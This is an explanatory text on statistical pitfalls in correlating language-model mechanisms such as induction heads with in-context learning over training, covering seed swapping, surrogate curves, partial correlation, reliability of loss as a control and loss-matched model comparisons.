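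Harris simulated ten neurons whose firing rates drifted slowly over 200 trials, and two kinds of behaviour that were unrelated to the neurons. One behaviour switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials, and the other drifted slowly, like the firing rates. He predicted the behaviour from the neurons by ordinary regression. The standard test gave a significant result in every one of 1,000 simulations for both kinds of behaviour.

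One method that worked was to swap sessions, comparing the neurons of one recording with the behaviour of another. For training runs, the seeds take the place of the sessions:

1. Train several models that differ only in their random seed, and save checkpoints at the same steps.
2. Correlate each model's induction score with its own token-loss difference, and add up the correlations.
3. Pair the induction score of each model with the token-loss difference of a randomly chosen other model, and add up again. Repeat this for every possible pairing.
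4. The p-value is the share of all pairings, including the true one, whose total is at least as high as that of the true pairing.

Heads in one model cannot affect another model, so the swapped pairs show how much correlation the trend and drift produce on their own. Harris recommends at least five sessions. Five sessions can be paired in 120 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008. In his simulations, the method produced no excess of false positives and still detected real links.

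Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, made a similar comparison using real recordings, correlating the firing rates of about 40,000 neurons in 58 mice with the price of Bitcoin at the time of each recording. The correlation was significant for 70.5% of the neurons, and for 34.7% after a strict correction for the number of tests. He then compared each correlation with those between the same neuron and 1,000 stretches of prices from other times. Only 5.6% of neurons remained significant, close to the 5% that a valid test should give.

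Seed swapping works only if the runs are interchangeable. If some models have a higher learning rate, so each training step changes their weights more, they may form induction heads sooner and also improve their token-loss difference sooner. True pairs will then fit better than swapped ones simply because both measurements in a true pair come from a run with the same learning rate. Initial weights that happen to speed up both changes would have the same effect, even in runs with identical settings.

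The method also fails when every seed changes at the same step. Suppose the induction score and the token-loss difference both jump from 0 to 1 after the 10th of 20 checkpoints in every run. The true pairs correlate perfectly, but so do the swapped ones, and the p-value is 1. This would happen even if induction heads caused the entire jump in the token-loss difference. Swapping in another seed's induction curve removes the causal link but leaves the data unchanged, because the curves are identical. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that there is no link, or to treat the high correlation in the swapped pairs as a measure of coincidence alone.

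The comparison can work if the seeds differ in timing. Suppose both curves jump after the 6th checkpoint in one run and after the 14th in another. The true pairs still correlate at 1, but the swapped pairs correlate at only 0.43. All of the test's power comes from such differences between runs, so it makes sense to report how much the timing varies between seeds and to save checkpoints often enough to see it. With only 15 checkpoints per run, two seeds that jump several hundred steps apart could easily look identical.

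### Shuffled, shifted and randomised curves

Training a large model five times is expensive. A researcher with a single run can instead generate surrogate series, which are artificial versions of one curve that keep some of its properties but remove any link to the other curve.

The easiest surrogate is a shuffled curve, with the checkpoints in random order. This test is much too lenient, because shuffling removes the curve's trend and drift as well as any link to the other curve. With 150 checkpoints, a shuffled curve almost always correlates with the other curve at less than 0.16 in magnitude. But the correlation between two unrelated drifting curves with autocorrelations of 0.95 has a standard deviation of about 0.36, so roughly two thirds of such pairs would pass as significant. If both curves also had a trend, nearly all pairs would pass. In Meijer's data, shuffling the prices still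 left 41.5% of the neurons significant.

Better surrogates preserve the autocorrelation. Phase randomisation breaks the curve down into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again, so the surrogate contains the same frequencies as the original. But Harris found that this method produces many false positives, because the surrogate always ends close to where it began. If the loss in a training run falls from 10 nats to 3, no surrogate made this way can do the same. The surrogates will therefore correlate less well with any other trending curve, and the real curve's correlation will look exceptional. A related method that uses short wavelets instead of waves did better in Harris's simulations, but not well enough.

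Another approach is to shift one curve in time. In a circular shift, whatever falls off the end goes back in at the beginning, which would put a leap from 3 nats to 10 in the middle of the loss curve. Harris found too many false positives here as well. His preferred version, the linear shift, discards the overhang:

1. Take the middle section of one curve and correlate it with the same section of the other.
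2. Move the section of the second curve by up to N checkpoints in either direction, and recalculate the correlation each time.
3. With N = 19, accept the link at the 5% level only if the unshifted correlation is stronger than all 38 shifted ones.

This keeps false positives below 5% if the curves are independent and the one being shifted is stationary, meaning its statistical properties don't change over time. In the simulations, it detected 89% to 100% of the real links. In Meijer's data, it left 4.2% of neurons significant.

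Training curves are not stationary, however, so the guarantee does not apply to them. Two straight lines correlate perfectly at every shift, so the test can never detect a link between them. Two curves that jump at the same step correlate best when unshifted, regardless of what caused the jumps, which could be a scheduled change in the learning rate.

It is also tempting to hold some checkpoints back and see whether a relationship fitted on the others predicts them. This technique, cross-validation, guards against overfitting but not against nonsense correlations. If a researcher fits on the odd-numbered checkpoints, each even-numbered one lies between two that are almost the same. Harris gives these false positive rates for unrelated neurons and behaviour:

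| Method | Switching behaviour | Drifting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard regression test | 100% | 100% |
| Linear shift | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Cross-validation, random trials held out | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, blocks of successive trials held out | 54% | 92% |
| Predicting later trials from earlier ones only | 1% | 61% |

For cross-validation, a false positive means that the neurons improved the prediction at all, a lower bar than significance. Even so, a 61% false-positive rate for predicting the future is rather discouraging. If a drift continues in the same direction, a false relationship found in earlier data will still predict later data.

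### Placebo behaviours and unrelated heads

The remaining comparisons use the original curves but change which quantities are compared. One option is to correlate the mechanism with a behaviour that it should not affect. For induction heads, this could be the loss on the second token of a text, since only one token comes before it and there is no earlier pattern to copy. Accuracy on factual questions without examples could also serve, though this is less certain. If the induction score correlates at 0.95 with the token-loss difference and at 0.93 with these placebo behaviours, the 0.95 correlation is weak evidence for a specific link.

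The comparison assumes that the placebo changes over training in much the same way as the real behaviour. Meijer's study shows why this matters. He correlated the activity of mouse neurons with Bitcoin prices as a placebo, and 70.5% of the neurons came out significant, which shows that the standard test is useless for such data. When he used a list of random numbers instead, only 4.9% did. If he had tried only the random numbers, the test would have seemed to work. They lacked the slow trends of the prices, and when he filtered those trends out of the prices, the share of significant neurons dropped sharply.

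The loss on the second token may have a similar defect. Losses after short contexts level off early in training, so this one may level off before induction heads form. It would then correlate only weakly with the induction score and make the token-loss difference's correlation look unusually strong. A better placebo would keep improving for as long as the token-loss difference does, or jump at around the same time.

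A researcher could also underestimate the link by using a placebo that induction heads affect as the baseline. Induction heads may affect more behaviours than one expects, especially if they match similar words as well as identical ones, as Olsson and colleagues propose. The supposed placebo could then correlate with the induction score for a causal reason.

The comparison can also run the other way, with the behaviour held fixed and the mechanism replaced. In a model with 144 attention heads, a researcher could measure how the attention pattern or weights of every head change during training, and correlate each of these curves with the token-loss difference. If 60 of the other heads correlate with it as strongly as the induction head does, there is little reason to single out the induction head. (This uses only the training curves. Switching off random heads in a finished model is a different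 test.)

This comparison assumes that the other heads have no part in the behaviour, but some clearly do. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so the scores of previous-token heads should correlate with anything that induction improves, and including them makes the comparison too strict. Using the overall size of a head's weights may make it too lenient, because a quantity that grows smoothly will not match a curve with a sudden jump, even if the induction head has nothing to do with that curve.

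Choosing the strongest of many correlations also makes a chance result more likely to look meaningful. Meijer found that some of his 40,000 neurons correlated with cryptocurrency prices at above 0.85. If a researcher picks the induction head because it has the strongest correlation of all 144 heads, the fair comparison is with the strongest correlation that 144 heads would produce by chance, not with a typical chance correlation. Seed swapping can provide that baseline if the researcher repeats the selection for every swapped pair.

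In Harris's most reliable method, the experimenter generates one of the two series at random, such as the times at which a task switches, and checks whether neural activity predicts the actual series better than other series the same random procedure could have produced. The test remains valid when the neural activity trends or drifts, and it is the only one of his methods that can show causation. A researcher could apply it to training by changing the conditions for copying at random times, but in an ordinary run nobody has randomised the induction score.

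## How can general improvement be controlled for?

The usual control is a partial correlation, which measures how strongly two quantities correlate after removing the part of each that a third quantity predicts. To test the claim about induction heads, a researcher could correlate the induction score with the token-loss difference and use the pretraining loss as the third quantity:

1. Across checkpoints, fit a line that predicts the induction score from the loss. If the line gives 0.40 at a loss of 3.5 nats and the checkpoint with that loss scores 0.46, its residual is 0.06.
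2. Fit another line that predicts the token-loss difference from the loss, and calculate its residuals in the same way.
3. Correlate the two sets of residuals.

A positive result means that checkpoints with stronger induction heads than expected from their loss also tend to gain more from context than expected.

The same number follows from three ordinary correlations. With M for the mechanism, D for the behaviour and L for the loss:

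partial correlation = [r(M,D) − r(M,L) × r(D,L)] ÷ √[(1 − r(M,L)²) × (1 − r(D,L)²)]

Suppose that mechanism and behaviour correlate at 0.90, and that their correlations with the loss are 0.95 and 0.93 in size. (Both are negative, because the loss falls while the other two rise, but the minus signs cancel in the product.) Then

(0.90 − 0.8835) ÷ √(0.0975 × 0.1351) ≈ 0.14

Controlling for loss therefore removes almost all of the 0.90 correlation between the mechanism and the behaviour. But if that correlation had been 0.93, the partial correlation would be 0.41, and with 0.87 it would be −0.12. Loss accounts for 90% of the variance in the mechanism and 86% of the variance in the behaviour, so the partial correlation describes only a small remainder. A slight error in any of the three input correlations can change it a lot.

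The remainder also drifts from checkpoint to checkpoint, so counting each checkpoint as an independent observation again overstates the evidence. If 150 checkpoints carry as much information as 8 independent observations, a partial correlation with one control must exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, report a partial correlation that rests on very few observations. To learn when a tiny change to a model grows large during further training, they trained a 77-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps and computed a sensitivity score at ten checkpoints. They then changed each checkpoint slightly, continued training the original and changed versions on the same data, and measured how fast the two diverged. The score correlated with this growth at 0.73, but the learning rate correlated with it at 0.87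 and the size of the weight updates at 0.89, so the score might just reflect how large the training steps were. After controlling for both, the correlation was 0.69, with a p-value of 0.057.

Ten checkpoints and two controls leave six degrees of freedom (10 − 2 − 2). Even if the checkpoints were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.94. Liu and colleagues then tested the score on three runs with different seeds, each time predicting a run left out of the fitting. Adding the score to simpler predictors, including the current training loss, reduced the prediction error by 4% and 6% for two outcomes and raised it by 3% and 4% for two others. They conclude that the score has no consistent advantage. The follow-up is not an exact replication because it measured growth over a different period, and with three runs the test could not have given a p-value below 0.25.

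### When the loss is an imperfect measure

Researchers control for loss to hold the model's general ability fixed, but loss is only a measure of that ability. If the reliability of loss (the share of its variance that comes from general ability) is below 1, controlling for loss removes too little of the effect of general ability.

Suppose that general ability explains everything. It correlates at 0.95 with the mechanism and at 0.93 with the behaviour, which have no other connection and therefore correlate at 0.95 × 0.93 = 0.8835. Controlling for true ability would leave exactly zero. If the available measure has a reliability of 0.9, its correlations with the mechanism and the behaviour are lower by a factor of √0.9, at 0.901 and 0.882, and

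(0.8835 − 0.795) ÷ √(0.188 × 0.222) ≈ 0.43

A reliability of 0.9 would count as very good in most fields, but it still leaves a correlation of 0.43 where there is no link. A reliability of 0.99 would leave a correlation of 0.07.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, make the general argument with simulated data for 120 summer days. Ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools correlate at 0.49, because heat increases both. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, reduces it only to 0.33, which is still highly significant. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the correlation remained significant after controlling for the ratings in 92% of cases.

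Larger samples make this worse, because the leftover correlation does not shrink as data accumulate and becomes easier to detect. With a reliability of 0.8 and underlying correlations of 0.4, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false positive rate of 9% for 300 observations. For 30,000 observations the rate is 25%, even though the underlying correlations are only 0.2.

Average loss may not capture the kind of ability that matters for the behaviour, even when it is averaged over 10,000 texts and has hardly any sampling error. Two models can have nearly the same loss and make quite different predictions. Liu and colleagues changed a model's weights by one part in 100,000 at their most sensitive checkpoint. After 200 more training steps, the changed model's top prediction differed from the original's for 35.7% of tokens, while the validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) was almost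 the same.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include the reliability of each measure in the calculation. They can also show how reliable a control must be for a conclusion to hold. For a single control this is easy to do by hand. If the measurement error is unrelated to the mechanism and the behaviour, a partial correlation drops to zero when the reliability equals

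r(M,L) × r(D,L) ÷ r(M,D)

For the partial correlation of 0.41 above, this gives 0.8835 ÷ 0.93 = 0.95. The 0.41 is therefore evidence of a specific link only if the loss measures general ability with a reliability above 0.95.

### Lines, curves and time trends

The forum post *Why controlling for a variable doesn't usually work* points out that controlling for a variable usually means only adding it to a linear approximation. This can fail badly over a training run. Suppose that at five checkpoints the loss has fallen by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, and that the mechanism and the behaviour both equal the square of that fall (0, 1, 4, 9 and 16). The best-fitting line gives −2, 2, 6, 10 and 14, which leaves residuals of 2, −1, −2, −1 and 2 for both quantities. The mechanism and the behaviour therefore have a partial correlation of 1 after controlling for loss, even though the loss completely determines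 both.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) used a flexible curve to control for general improvement during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a specific task. The models learnt to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured accuracy on test items like those in the training data (in-domain accuracy) and on seven other test sets. A model that gets better at the task will tend to improve on all of them, so a raw correlation between two test sets could just reflect general improvement. To control for this, the researchers predicted accuracy on each of the seven sets from in-domain accuracy, using a generalised additive model, which fits a smooth curve instead of a line. They then correlated the residuals between test sets.

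The partial correlations between test sets showed no consistent pattern. Two test sets could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and the correlations were no stronger in larger models or with a different training set. Some of this variation is probably noise. The OPT models scored between 50% and 52% on one of the test sets, where guessing gives 50%, so their residuals there can't contain much information. Fitting straight lines gave much the same results as fitting curves, but that may not hold for pretraining, where induction heads form abruptly.

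An abrupt change causes problems whether the fitted curve is flexible or stiff. In a single run the loss falls almost steadily, so each loss value corresponds to one moment in training, and a curve that can follow any function of the loss can also follow any function of time. Suppose the induction score and the token-loss difference both jump when the loss passes 4 nats. A very flexible curve fits both jumps and leaves only noise in the residuals, even if induction heads caused the jump in the token-loss difference. A stiff curve leaves part of each jump in the residuals, which then correlate strongly even if the jumps are unrelated. With only one run, no choice of curve solves this problem.

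Detrending, which removes a function of the training step instead of a function of the loss, involves the same choice. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, show how much can depend on it. They fine-tuned three language models on six tasks with five runs for each combination, 90 runs in all. In each run they tracked the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data, along with a measure of how differently individual training examples pull on the model's weights. They expected the two to rise together, and calculated the correlation within each run in five ways:

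| Analysis | Mean correlation | Positive runs, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Curves as measured | 0.841 | 90 |
| Linear trend removed | 0.772 | 89 |
| Quadratic trend removed | 0.468 | 82 |
| Logarithmic trend removed | 0.435 | 79 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.587 | 85 |

Removing a linear trend makes little difference to the correlation, but removing a quadratic or logarithmic trend reduces it by almost half. In the largest of the three models, Qwen3-1.7B, the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.31 after logarithmic detrending and was positive in only 23 of 30 runs. Training curves are usually steep at first and flat later, so subtracting a straight line probably removes too little. The curves alone are not enough to determine which trend to remove.

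Li and colleagues treat runs, not checkpoints, as their independent observations. This deals with drift, but not with a trend that the fitted formula fails to capture, because that trend would be there in every run. The 79 positive runs are therefore good evidence that the correlation is not an accident of single runs, but they can't rule out a shared time course. (Li and colleagues also intervened directly. In a separate experiment on constructed data they made the pulls of different examples more alike during training, which narrowed the accuracy gap, though mostly because the models fitted the training data less well.)

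### Changes between checkpoints

Correlating the changes between checkpoints, rather than the values themselves, avoids the need to choose a trend. If a quantity rises by the same amount at every checkpoint, apart from noise, its changes have no trend. When Granger and Newbold used changes instead of values, the misleading correlations between their random walks mostly disappeared.

The main drawback of correlating changes is that measurement noise can hide a real link. Suppose the mechanism drives the behaviour, so that both move by the same random step between checkpoints, with a variance of 1, and each measurement has its own independent error with a variance of 4. A change is the difference between two measurements, so its error has a variance of 8. The correlation between the changes is then 1 ÷ (1 + 8) ≈ 0.11, which a researcher with few checkpoints would probably miss. Over windows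 of ten checkpoints, the shared movement has a variance of 10 and the error variance is still 8, so the correlation rises to 10 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.56. But longer windows leave fewer independent changes to correlate.

Changes can also have a trend of their own. If two unrelated quantities both grow with the logarithm of the step number, each changes about seven times as much between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as between steps 10,000 and 11,000, so their changes correlate perfectly. Shared trends like this are likely in practice, because almost everything in a model changes faster early in training. Placing each checkpoint at, say, 1.2 times the step number of the last would make the changes equal in size for logarithmic growth, but not for other kinds.

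Comparing changes over the same hundred steps may miss the link between induction heads and the token-loss difference if the difference responds a few hundred steps after the heads form. A short delay hardly affects the correlation between the levels of the two measures. A researcher can compare changes at several delays, but each additional delay adds another chance of finding a coincidental correlation.

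### Seeds at the same step

With several runs from different seeds, a researcher can remove a shared trend without knowing its shape. At each step, the researcher subtracts the average over all seeds from each seed's induction score, and does the same for the token-loss difference. If three seeds have induction scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at step 1,000, the centred values are −0.2, 0 and 0.2. Subtracting the average removes any change that is the same in every seed. The researcher can then check whether the seeds that are ahead in one quantity are also ahead in the other.

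*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) uses this method for robot controllers that learn by imitating demonstrations. More training lowers a controller's prediction error and raises the robot's success rate, so the two correlate across checkpoints even if the error gives no information beyond the amount of training. The study subtracts each training budget's mean from both variables and recalculates the correlation. It then shuffles values within budgets 10,000 times to see how strong a correlation would arise by chance.

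The study also simulates a case in which prediction error has no relationship to success beyond the effect of training budget. The simulation gives every checkpoint the average success rate for its training budget, repeats the robot trials 5,000 times, and records the resulting correlations. The observed correlation has to be unusually strong compared with these. For induction heads, a researcher could simulate token-loss differences that depend only on the training step, add realistic noise, and correlate them with the real induction scores.

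Comparing seeds does not remove a common cause that differs between them, such as favourable initial weights. Controlling for loss as well would help, because it would compare seeds at the same step with the same loss. Liu and colleagues did a similar check by pairing checkpoints from different seeds at the same step, with losses within 0.05 nats and nearly equal learning rates. They then compared the more sensitive checkpoint in each pair with the less sensitive one. Across ten pairs, the median differences were close to zero, at 0.003 for how far the updates diverged and −0.002 for the share of changed predictions. The pairs came from only three runs, so this is weak evidence, but it gives little reason to believe that the earlier 0.69 would persist under these controls.

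Comparing seeds is also difficult because they may hardly differ. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained six seeds each of a transformer and two models without standard attention, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text. From step 80 onwards, the log probabilities that any two of these 18 models gave to the same words correlated at 0.93 or more. The models could still differ in copying, which affects a minority of words. But a test that compares seeds will probably have most of its power in the short period when some have formed induction heads and others have not.

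### Which variable should be held fixed?

Adding a control can make an estimate worse. It depends on where the control stands among the causes and effects. In the case of induction heads, at least three paths are plausible:

- **General ability → stronger induction heads, and general ability → larger gain from context.** The heads and the gain then correlate without affecting each other, and holding general ability fixed removes the correlation.
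- **Stronger induction heads → larger gain from context → lower total loss.** The loss is now a result of the effect under study, and holding it fixed removes part of that effect.
- **Loss on early tokens → total loss ← gain from context.** The loss has two causes, and holding it fixed makes them correlate even if they are unrelated.

Total loss is on all three paths, because it reflects general ability and also contains the gain from context. Let B be the baseline loss on early tokens and G the average gain from context relative to it, so that the total loss is B − G. If B and G are independent and vary equally, their correlations with the loss are 0.71 and −0.71, and the formula gives

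partial correlation of B and G = (0 + 0.5) ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5) = 1

If the total loss is 3.0 nats, a checkpoint with a baseline (B) of 3.4 must have a gain (G) of 0.4, and one with a baseline of 3.6 must have a gain of 0.6. The correlation between B and G at a fixed total loss is therefore 1, even if their overall variances differ. So a component that helped only with early tokens, and did not improve the use of context, would seem to harm in-context learning once the researcher controlled for total loss.

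Controlling for total loss can hide a real effect. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, the strength of the induction heads has a variance of 1, the gain equals this strength plus unrelated noise with a variance of 0.25, and the baseline varies independently with a variance of 0.05. The heads then produce most of the variation in the gain, and their strength correlates with the gain at 0.89. Controlling for total loss cuts this correlation to 0.37, because most of the variation in the loss also comes from the heads. Controlling for the baseline leaves it at 0.89.

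Psychologists face a similar problem when they study metacognition, people's ability to judge how well they are doing at a task. They often hold task performance equal, by adjusting the difficulty or by controlling for performance statistically. *Confounding in Studies on Metacognition* argues that this is not a safe default, and that controlling for a variable merely because it correlates with the effect may introduce bias as easily as remove it. The risk is greater with language models, because the gain from context is arithmetically part of the total loss.

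The loss at an early position is a better control for the token-loss difference. With L(50) held fixed, the token-loss difference L(50) − L(500) can vary only through L(500). This tests whether, among checkpoints that predict token 50 equally well, those with stronger induction heads predict token 500 better, which is close to what people mean by the claim. The control is not ideal, because induction heads can also copy from the first 49 tokens, so L(50) includes some of their effect. The loss at an earlier position, such as the fifth, would include less of it, but losses after short contexts level off early in training and can't account for general improvement after that point.

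For few-shot tasks, the obvious control is accuracy on the same items without examples, but this accuracy is measured with sampling error. If the true accuracy is about 5% and the test has 100 items, the sampling error has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If true accuracy varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the reliability of the measurement is 9 ÷ (9 + 4.75) ≈ 0.65, and the control would miss much of the general improvement. With 1,000 items, the reliability would be 0.95. More items do not help if the model fails without examples only because it can't tell what the task is. Accuracy with shuffled answers, the baseline Todd and colleagues used, may then be a better control.

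Controlling for the training step avoids the arithmetical link with the gain, but it assumes that all seeds are equally advanced at a given step, such as step 1,000. In a single run, it can only remove a trend. With several seeds, controlling for both the step and an early-position loss seems the most defensible approach, although doing so leaves little variation to analyze.

None of these controls can rule out a common cause that nobody has measured. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) studied how to predict whether adding a vector to a model's internal activations will change its behaviour as intended. Their best predictor had a correlation of 0.76 with success, and 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the model layer. They still warn that an unknown third variable could be causing both. A correlation that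 remains after a control rules out only the controlled variable as the explanation, and only if the researcher measured that variable well.

### Comparing words instead of checkpoints

Michaelov and colleagues use regression in a way that avoids most of the trouble with trends. They trained and released 1,314 checkpoints, and analysed 1,418 in all, including those of existing open models with up to 12 billion parameters. For each checkpoint they fitted a separate regression across about 78,000 words, each in its sentence. The regression predicts the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word from three things:

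- how common the word is
- its 5-gram probability, meaning how often it follows the preceding four words in a large body of text
- how similar in meaning it is to the words before it

Each regression uses words as its observations, all from the same checkpoint, so training time is constant and can't create a correlation. Training time varies only when the researchers compare coefficients across successive checkpoints. In every model, the weight on word frequency rose first, then fell as the weight on 5-gram probability rose, before both levelled off. At the peak of the frequency phase, the three predictors explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. After the earliest steps, they always explained at least half.

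The regressions also separate the effects of correlated predictors. Michaelov and colleagues used two measures of similarity. One correlates at almost 0.7 with word frequency, and its raw correlation with the models' predictions changed over training in nearly the same way as frequency's did. The other measure's correlation followed a different course. Once the regression included word frequency and 5-gram probability, most of the difference between the two measures disappeared, and both showed a similarity effect that emerged fairly early and lasted.

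A researcher could add a fourth predictor to such a regression, indicating whether the rule that induction heads follow could copy the word from earlier in the text. Its coefficient would show how much more probable the model makes copyable words than other words that are equally common, equally predictable from the last four words, and equally close to the topic. This would measure copying fairly cleanly at each checkpoint, and the other coefficients would capture much of the model's general improvement. The researcher would have to replace the sentences with longer texts, because a single sentence rarely contains much to copy. The copying coefficient would still form a curve over training, so correlating it with the induction score would have all the problems of correlating two trending curves.

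### Has anyone controlled for loss in the case of induction heads?

None of these four studies tests the relationship between in-context learning and induction heads. Boglioni and colleagues compare test sets with one another, Li and colleagues study overfitting, Liu and colleagues study the stability of training, and Michaelov and colleagues explain word probabilities. No published study seems to correlate induction scores with in-context learning over pretraining while holding the loss fixed. As Yin and Steinhardt summarise it, the original case for a link between the two is that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time and that removing the heads impairs in-context learning.

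*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) comes closest. It compares eight small open models and finds a rank correlation of 0.57 between a model's highest induction score and its gain from context, with a p-value of 0.139. The paper calls this suggestive, which is about right for eight models. The highest scores all fell between 0.87 and 0.98, which left little variation to correlate with the gain. The correlation also doesn't control for loss. It would be a mistake to dismiss loss as a confounder because its association with the gain was not significant, since even a strong confounder could fail to reach significance in a sample this small. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* quotes researchers in other fields who dismissed a possible confounder for that reason.

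*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* compares models at fixed checkpoints, which removes the time trend, but its outcome is how well a model's predictions match human reading behaviour. The paper reports 200 correlations between this outcome and two attention-head scores, including the prefix-matching score. The correlations for prefix matching were mostly negative in GPT-2 models and mostly positive in Pythia models. None of the 200 remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

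*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for when induction heads form. On held-out models, the formula predicts the timing about as well without model size as with it, at least for most of the measures the paper uses. Larger models usually have a lower loss at the same step, so if size makes little difference to the timing, the heads probably do not form at a fixed value of the loss. That would make it easier to separate head formation from general loss reduction statistically. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) tests how induction heads relate to in-context learning, but it does so by training models with equal amounts of computation and by removing heads, rather than by statistical control.

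Researchers could run such a test on existing models. The Pythia family includes nine additional seeds for each of its sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, with checkpoints from throughout training, so seeds can be compared at the same step. Researchers would still need to measure whether those seeds differ enough in when their induction heads form.

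## Do models with the same loss learn equally well from context?

They often do if they share an architecture and a training corpus. If the corpus differs, two models with practically the same loss can be 40 percentage points apart on a few-shot task. The evidence comes from loss-matched comparisons. Instead of regressing out loss, the researcher picks models that have the same loss to begin with:

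1. Measure the loss of several checkpoints of each model on the same held-out texts.
2. Pair up checkpoints of different models whose losses are equal, or nearly so.
3. Compare the token-loss difference, few-shot accuracy or few-shot gain within each pair.

This means the researcher doesn't have to choose between a line and a curve. But if two models have the same overall loss, the one that gains more from context must still predict early tokens worse. Their losses per token are also comparable only if both models split text into the same tokens, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. If the tokens differ, the researcher should divide each model's total loss on a text by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens.

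Two models with the same loss can be at different stages of learning to use context. Suppose that models A and B both have a loss of 3.0 nats, but A answers 60% of few-shot items correctly and B only 30%. B may lack an ability that A has, or it may be about to acquire that ability and reach 60% at a loss of 2.95. In the second case, the comparison shows only that B acquires the ability slightly later than A.

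Naomi Saphra describes a similar worry in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Her coauthors had fine-tuned text classifiers from different random seeds, and the models fell into clusters that generalised differently to new data. One cluster might have been an earlier stage of the other, in which case some runs were just slower. So the researchers looked at several checkpoints of each run. Models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly tied to it during training, which suggests that they were stuck there. Some other models did move to the better cluster.

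For in-context learning, the equivalent check is to plot few-shot accuracy against loss for many checkpoints of both models. If B's curve joins A's at a slightly lower loss, B developed the ability later than A. If the curves stay apart at every loss that both models reach, something other than loss causes the difference in accuracy.

### One curve for models of different sizes

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted such curves for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On each of 12 tasks, the points from all three models fell on the same curve. They trained these models on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens.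 The final checkpoints of these models largely shared a curve too.

A small model needs more text than a large one to reach a given loss, so the points that coincide come from different stages of training. A shared time trend therefore can't explain why they match. This match is better evidence than the correlations between loss and task performance, which ranged from −0.83 to −0.99, because any two curves that trend over time can correlate that strongly.

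Du and colleagues saw the same pattern in data they read off published figures for LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, except that the largest model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss during the first 10% of its training. They suspect smoothing of the published curves caused this, but could not check.

On eight of the 12 tasks, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. Two of these tasks consist of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems. Du and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. A threshold in the loss also implies a threshold in model size. If the amount of training text is fixed, the loss of a model with N parameters roughly follows

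L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ ÷ N)^α

where L∞ is the loss of an infinitely large model, and N₀ and α are constants. The loss falls below a threshold η once N exceeds N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α). With N₀ = 100 million, L∞ = 1.7 and α = 0.25 (invented values), a threshold of 2.2 corresponds to 1.6 billion parameters. Smaller models would only guess, and the ability would seem to come from size.

Du and colleagues still found the threshold when they repeated the analysis of the exam questions using the probability that the model gives to the right answer. They did this because sceptics have argued that such jumps are an artefact of scoring each answer as either right or wrong. They also tried the Brier score, the sum of squared errors over all answer options, for which lower is better. It improved even before the threshold, but until then it was no better than 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four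 options a probability of 25% (0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75).

If few-shot accuracy depended on loss alone, a model's induction score would not help predict its few-shot accuracy once its loss was known. Induction heads could still matter by helping to lower the loss. But Du and colleagues' tasks are not well suited to testing whether few-shot accuracy depends on loss alone. Eight of the 12 use prompts with worked examples, and on some of these the examples can do little more than show the format. TriviaQA, for instance, asks for facts that the model must already know. The two reading tasks require the model to use a passage in the prompt, but not to learn a task from examples.

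### Llama and Mamba

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, extended the comparison to different architectures. Llama is a transformer. Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention heads and carries a summary of fixed size from one token to the next. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, the researchers plotted the loss on test questions, measured on the correct answer only, against the loss on general text. The curves followed a shifted power law:

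test loss = K × (loss on general text − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given corpus could reach on each kind of text, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Changing the model's size, the length of its context window or the optimiser settings left the checkpoints on the same curve. Changing the architecture moved the curve slightly, while changing the training corpus moved it a lot.

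One pair consisted of a Mamba and a Llama model, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on 8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Both had a loss of 2.90 on new text from that collection. On HellaSwag, where the model continues a description of an everyday situation, their losses were 3.01 and 3.02. Their losses differed more on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, at 5.27 for Mamba and 5.73 for Llama. In all six such pairs, the two models' average losses on the test questions differed by at most 0.18.

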